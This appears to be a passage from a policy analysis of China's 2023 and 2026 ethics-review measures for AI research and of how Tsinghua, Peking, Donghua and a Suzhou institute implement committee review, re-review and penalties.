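Under Article 34 of the 2023 Measures, a listed project does not need expert re-review if the state already controls the activity through administrative approval or a similar measure, and ethical compliance is a condition of approval or part of the supervision. The university committee must still review the project.

The 2023 wording leaves it unclear whether algorithm filing (备案) is similar enough to approval to count. Filing means giving the authorities details of an algorithm without having to ask for permission. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide to AI regulation from the law firm Han Kun by 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), explains that the duty to file applies to recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", deep synthesis services with the same features, and the companies that supply the technology for those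 deep synthesis services. These categories clearly overlap with the re-review list.

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures expressly includes registration, filing and approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and it keeps the condition about ethical compliance. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. This would help to meet the condition, but the 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement.

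The exemption will probably help companies more than universities. These controls apply to services, and a laboratory starting to develop a model usually has no service to file or register, so it can't avoid re-review now by planning to file later. A laboratory that wants to improve a recommender already on file has a better case for exemption. Neither set of Measures requires anyone outside the university to confirm that an exemption applies.

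### What changed for universities in 2026

Eleven bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the draft AI rules in August 2025. The Ministry of Education wasn't one of them, although the draft already directed centrally run universities to their own ministries for re-review. The final version followed on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The industry ministry announced it on 3 April, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

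The draft required an AI ethics committee only at institutions with the "necessary prerequisites", which would have given a university with few resources an excuse not to form one. The final Article 9 instead requires institutions to set one up in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Geopolitechs takes this to mean every university that develops AI, but the reference to Article 4 more likely restores that article's condition that the research must touch a sensitive area. This would also match Zhao Jingwu's 2025 argument that a review committee should be compulsory only for sensitive research. It is also unclear whether a university needs a separate committee for AI or can add AI experts to its existing one.

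The list hardly changed. The draft and the final version both repeat the three AI items from 2023 and still don't define them. The industry and science ministries now share responsibility for updating the AI list, so they could add examples or thresholds without rewriting the Measures.

A bigger change is that provincial or central authorities can set up service centres within existing institutions. A university without a capable committee can commission a centre to review its AI projects, and an authority can commission one to re-review projects. Under the draft, the same centre could have reviewed and re-reviewed a project, checking its own work. The final Article 11 forbids this. However, it doesn't stop a centre from advising a laboratory on its application and then re-reviewing the project, which is a similar conflict of interest.

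In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme for the new system. Xinhua reports that it will start in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI industry. These regions are to refine their own review rules, help institutions form committees, explore service centres and turn experience from reviews into technical standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026) describes the participants as "AI innovation entities", including enterprises, so the programme may focus more on companies than on universities. The technical standards could still help university committees if they define "strong" effects and "highly autonomous" systems.

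## What Tsinghua, Peking and other universities did, and where practice falls short

Chinese universities publish little about individual ethics reviews. For AI projects, the best evidence is usually the ethics statement at the end of a journal article, where researchers name the committee that approved their study. These statements can only show approvals, because a rejected study should never reach a journal. University charters describe what a committee is supposed to do, but its actual practice may differ.

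### Tsinghua University

Tsinghua had ethics committees outside medicine before the 2022 Opinions. Its psychology department's committee approved the experiment in *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, published in 2021. The Research Ethics Committee of Tsinghua University approved the research in *A Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface Based on Visual Evoked Potential and Pupillary Response*, which also appeared before the Opinions.

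The clearest example of an approved AI study also comes from the psychology department. *Automating psychological hypothesis generation with AI* (Tong, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to extract causal claims from 43,312 psychology articles. The researchers linked the claims in a graph, which they used to generate 130 hypotheses about well-being. Three professors compared some of these with ideas from doctoral students and from Claude 2, another language model. The department's board approved the study on 12 March 2023, about three weeks before the science ministry published its draft of the 2023 Measures. The study would have looked familiar to a psychology board because it needed people to write and rate hypotheses.

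The approval came two days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and four months before Anthropic released Claude 2, so the board is unlikely to have seen a plan that named both models. Perhaps the plan referred to language models in general, or the researchers reported a change of models later and did not mention it in the article. Any such change mattered little here, because the participants only wrote hypotheses or judged text. In a trial where students confide in a chatbot, changing the model after approval could alter the risks considerably.

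Tsinghua also has a university-level Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which has approved at least one AI project. *Fast Human Motion reconstruction from sparse inertial measurement units* describes a system that works out a person's movements from a few wearable sensors. Only two people, both authors, appeared in the demonstrations, and the other results came from open datasets. This was probably an easy case, but it shows that the committee reviews AI engineering as well as medicine.

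The ethics statement in *Investigating links between Internet literacy, Internet use, and Internet addiction* gives the committee's name as "Tsinghua University Science and Technology Ethics Committee (Humanities, Social Sciences and Engineering)". The words in brackets suggest that the committee has divisions by field, and most AI projects would presumably go to this one. Neither statement gives the committee's founding date or mentions a panel for AI. Tsinghua could still have such a panel, since authors normally name only the body that approved their study.

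Tsinghua's principles on AI in education, announced in *Tsinghua University releases comprehensive guiding principles for AI use in education* (Tsinghua University, 2025), govern how teachers and students use AI tools. For example, students must not submit copied AI output as their own work. The principles also forbid using sensitive or unauthorised data to train or run AI models, which an ethics committee would check too. However, they do not set up any review of research projects. Wang Shuaiguo, the main drafter, describes extending them to academic research as a possible later step.

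### Peking University

Peking University's ethics committees seem more scattered. According to *How the Spouse's Retirement Affects the Cognitive Health of Individuals in China*, the university's Biomedical Ethics Review Committee approved the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey. The School of Chinese as a Second Language has its own ethics committee, which approved the experiment in *Positive cross-linguistic influence in the representation and processing of sentence-final particle le*. Neither study involved AI, so it is unclear where a computer scientist at Peking would apply. It might be the biomedical committee, a committee in their own school, or a university-wide body that neither article mentions.

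Peking's academic committee is the university's highest academic body. Its 2023 annual report (北京大学, *北京大学学术委员会年度工作报告*) covers new departments, degree programmes and research misconduct, and its 2024 report covers similar topics. Neither mentions ethics review of research. They describe a 学术道德委员会, which an English reader could mistake for an ethics committee, but it handles academic misconduct and doesn't assess the risks of planned studies. The lack of any mention of ethics review is only weak evidence about whether Peking has a science and technology ethics committee, because such a committee might report to the research office instead.

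Peking University's cybersecurity and IT office also drafted security rules for large AI models in November 2025 and sent them to the university's AI development committee, according to the office's newsletter, *网信工作动态* (2025). The rules came from network security work and requests for better management of AI applications. They are not a research ethics procedure, and nothing in the newsletter suggests that the committee reviews individual studies.

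None of these documents records a Peking University committee approving an AI study. They are weak evidence of how many have been approved, though, because they are only a handful of articles and reports, and the university's researchers publish a great deal of AI work.

### Two charters compared

Two other institutions have published their ethics committee charters. Donghua University in Shanghai adopted *东华大学科技伦理委员会章程（试行）* on 30 January 2024, two months after the 2023 Measures took effect. The University of Science and Technology of China's Suzhou institute issued *中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院科技伦理委员会章程* on 17 April 2026.

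| | Donghua | Suzhou institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Covered only by the general national categories | Named as a field and as one of three types of review |
| Standards for data and algorithms | Privacy rules for research participants, nothing on algorithms | None |
| Expert re-review | Full procedure and the national list | No procedure |
| AI expert on the committee | Not required | Not required |
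| Members needed for a meeting | Half the committee | Five, including an outsider |
| First decision on whether to apply | Project leader | Project leader |

Donghua copied most of its charter from the Measures, but its changes are unhelpful for AI. Article 2 repeats the four national categories, which include some research that involves no people or animals. Article 4 limits the charter to research involving the human body or animals. A project leader must apply for review if the project falls within Article 2, but a leader who wants to avoid review can cite Article 4.

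Article 17 of the Donghua charter, which sets the standards for review, closely follows Article 15 of the Measures but omits the paragraph on data and algorithms. Yet the appendix keeps the full re-review list, including systems able to mobilise public opinion. Donghua's committee could therefore have to do the preliminary review of such a system with no standard for algorithms in its own charter, and would have to use the national text, which still applies.

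Another problem is the quorum of half the members, which is four people on a seven-member committee, while the Measures require at least five. Donghua may have a larger committee. Hasty copying seems the most likely explanation for at least some of these faults, because the articles on penalties still refer to violations of "these Measures" (本办法), although the document uses the word "charter" elsewhere.

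The Suzhou charter is much clearer that AI researchers may need to apply. It requires advance approval for big data and AI projects "related to" AI ethics, but doesn't explain which projects these are. The institute's application guide defines them as AI research that may pose ethical risks to health, human dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The project leader therefore still has to judge whether a project is risky, much as at Donghua.

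The guide also has applicants decide, and tick a box to record, whether their project is one of the three AI items on the re-review list and whether any data about individuals need a separate biomedical review. These boxes are useful because a false written answer is easier to prove than an omission. But neither the charter nor the guide explains what happens after an applicant ticks a listed item. Suzhou lacks the procedure that Donghua has, though it pays much more attention to AI.

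The Suzhou charter was also out of date when the institute issued it in April 2026. The institute's leaders had approved it in January, two months before the 2026 AI Measures, and the issued version doesn't mention the Measures. It still allows approval with modifications, which the Measures drop for AI projects, and it doesn't require the AI experts that the Measures call for.

Some of its other provisions are better than the national minimum. The university's main ethics committee must confirm the members and receives an annual report, so someone outside the institute sees the committee's work. The committee's office must publish the members' names, the procedures and contact details online. No administrator may approve a project that the committee hasn't agreed to. However, the office also decides whether a submitted project needs review at all, which is awkward because it is part of the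 research department, and that department wants to win grants.

### Late or missing committees

Universities moved at different speeds. China University of Mining and Technology adopted its rules in December 2023, the month the Measures took effect, and Donghua followed in January 2024. The Suzhou charter came more than two years later, although the institute may have had earlier rules and its parent university already had a committee.

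Evidence on practice more broadly is mainly expert opinion. 周 and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research institutes and companies working on AI and similar technologies had no ethics committee, and that some institutions knew they should have one but deliberately avoided it. They thought universities took the matter fairly seriously, at least in medicine. They gave no figures for these claims.

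周 and colleagues write that institutions train reviewers poorly, value speed over quality and neglect follow-up after the first review. For this they cite one survey, a 2023 study of institutions in 11 provinces by 赵雪梅 and colleagues. Because the survey came out before the Measures did, it is better evidence of the problem the Measures were meant to solve than of whether they worked.

A university without a committee may still be following the rules, because its research may not count as "sensitive" or it may commission another institution's committee. Counting every university without a committee as a violator would overstate the number of violations, possibly by a lot.

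### Medical models and missing expertise

Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, traces the ethics committee back to medicine. In 1975 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its principles for medical research, to require that an independent committee consider each experiment on people. Chinese medical ethicists proposed hospital committees in 1994, and the government later extended this type of committee to AI.

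The medical model works reasonably well for AI studies with participants. The board that reviewed Tong and colleagues' study could ask whether the students had consented and what would happen to their answers. The model works less well when the people at risk never take part, a weakness written into Donghua's charter. Nobody can collect consent forms from everyone who might later read an AI model's false news stories, and a committee used to looking for harm to participants may conclude that there is no harm.

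It is harder to find out whether committee members understand AI. Under the two charters, committees should include experts with a relevant scientific background, but on a small committee these could be a chemist and a biologist, with no AI specialist. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told the journalist 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees varied in competence. Liu wants each committee to include specialists in the technology under review or at least to hire independent advisers. This is one expert's view, and Liu's examples were brain-computer interfaces and stem cells in hospitals. The problem could be smaller at a university with a strong computer science department, if the committee consults that department's staff.

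Both charters already allow outside advisers, who have no vote. This is a simple remedy, but it only works if the committee notices that it needs advice. 周 and colleagues also want committees to be officially certified, which Article 41 of the Measures encourages. Certification schemes so far serve mostly medical institutions, so one for AI would need its own standards.

Huang partly defends committees with little technical knowledge, arguing that a committee exists mainly to reach a judgement that people with different backgrounds can accept, and that a fair procedure matters more than winning a theoretical argument. This seems right for questions such as how much risk to students is acceptable, but a fair procedure doesn't help a committee notice that a model can reproduce private messages from its training data.

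### Review as a formality

Zhao Jingwu wrote in 2025 that ethics review in China had in practice become a formality. Zhou and colleagues blame grant deadlines for committees that merely stamp applications, and add that some projects get no real review even after they win funding. These are expert opinions, and neither source gives figures for how often this happens, although given the incentives it would be surprising if it were rare.

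The Suzhou institute handles the deadline problem sensibly. It issues a certificate that researchers can use for only one grant application, and they must apply for a formal review if they win the money. The committee can then read the plan properly, without a deadline, once the project is going ahead. The weakness is that the guide describes no check that project leaders keep their promise to apply again, and a funded laboratory has a strong incentive to start work right away.

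The guide also relaxes the consent standard for old human samples. In principle, researchers who reuse them should have the donors' signed consent, but the guide waives this "for now" because of practical circumstances and tells applicants to choose the exemption if they can't contact the donors. This could affect an AI project that trains on old tissue slides. The exemption may be reasonable in many cases, but a committee would normally decide that case by case.

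Liu Yao, who runs the research office at a hospital affiliated with the University of Science and Technology of China, suggested to Zhang that AI could do basic checks, such as flagging a research plan that lists 20 participants when the consent form lists 200. Reviewers would then have more time to weigh risks and benefits, which Liu would leave to people. This would help an overworked committee, but it would not change one that intends to approve every application.

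Zhao's proposals go deeper. Zhao regards ethics review as a judgement about whether research is reasonable, based on social norms that nobody can enforce in court. A university could then have one body for general ethics work and a separate review committee, compulsory only in sensitive fields. Zhao would require review in three situations:

- a new way of applying AI
- research with unusually serious ethical risks
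- work by technology companies that act as gatekeepers

The authorities would consider the result alongside a security risk assessment when deciding what controls to impose.

The last idea is probably the most useful, because a committee has more reason to be careful if somebody will act on its findings. The narrower triggers are riskier because, although fewer cases would leave more time for each one, a routine trial of a chatbot on students might fall outside all three, and those students still need protection. Someone would also have to define "sensitive" before the proposal could work.

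### Finding projects that should have been reviewed

A committee can review only the projects it knows about. 周 and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report projects on the re-review list, because some will avoid review on purpose and others will miss it by accident. The Suzhou tick-boxes help some of those who would miss it by accident, but not researchers who never open the form.

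A university research office that keeps a record of every grant could use those records to identify AI projects and ask each project leader for a risk assessment. Neither charter requires this. The work would be tedious, but much less so than investigating a project after it has gone wrong.

### Investigations and penalties

Articles 46 to 51 of the 2023 Measures cover breaches. As under the 2022 Opinions, a university investigates its own people unless the university is under suspicion. The authorities supervise investigations and handle major cases.

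Under this arrangement, a university can get a laboratory's records quickly and knows who works there, but it stands to lose money and reputation if it finds a serious breach. If its ethics committee approved a dangerous project without reading the plan, the failure would arguably be the university's own, because the university runs the committee, and the case should go to the authority above. The Measures don't make this clear, so a university could blame a few committee members and investigate the case internally.

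In 2023 Peking University received 30 leads about possible misconduct, 24 from higher authorities and only three directly. In 2024 it received 20, including 14 from higher authorities. The university evidently isn't left entirely to police itself. However, the reports don't give the outcomes, and the figures cover academic misconduct in general. Outsiders can spot plagiarism by reading an article, but they would rarely know that a laboratory had trained a model without approval.

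Donghua copied the national list of violations into its charter and, like the Measures, leaves the penalties to other laws, so researchers can't learn from the charter what penalties they would face. Suzhou says it will punish and discipline people who do unreviewed research in sensitive fields, and its committee's office can ask the main university committee to stop their experiments. Suzhou's threat is more credible, though its charter doesn't specify the punishments either.

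Zhao leaves open whether legal liability can fix empty reviews, and there is reason to doubt it. Heavier penalties would deter researchers from skipping review, but a committee that approves everything would still give them an approval that protects them. To punish the committee, someone would have to show that it neglected its duty, which is difficult when the standards are as loose as "fairness" and "controllability".

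### Missing figures

None of the charters, university reports and commentaries discussed here says how many university committees have registered, how many AI projects have gone to expert re-review, or how many people or institutions have faced sanctions. These figures would help a lot in judging whether the system works.

The government should already have the first two, because universities must register their committees and listed projects on the national platform. The platform's user manual dates from November 2023, before the Measures took effect, so it contains no totals.

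Some provinces appear to have prepared for re-review. 周 and colleagues report that Sichuan's science department asked institutions to nominate ethics experts for a provincial pool, preferably people with training or experience in ethics review. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had started similar work by 2024. These preparations show that the authorities expected cases, but not that any AI project reached a panel.

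Universities could publish totals with little effort and without revealing research secrets. The number of rejections and required changes at each university would be even more informative, because a committee that has approved several hundred AI projects without ever asking for a change is probably not reading them.
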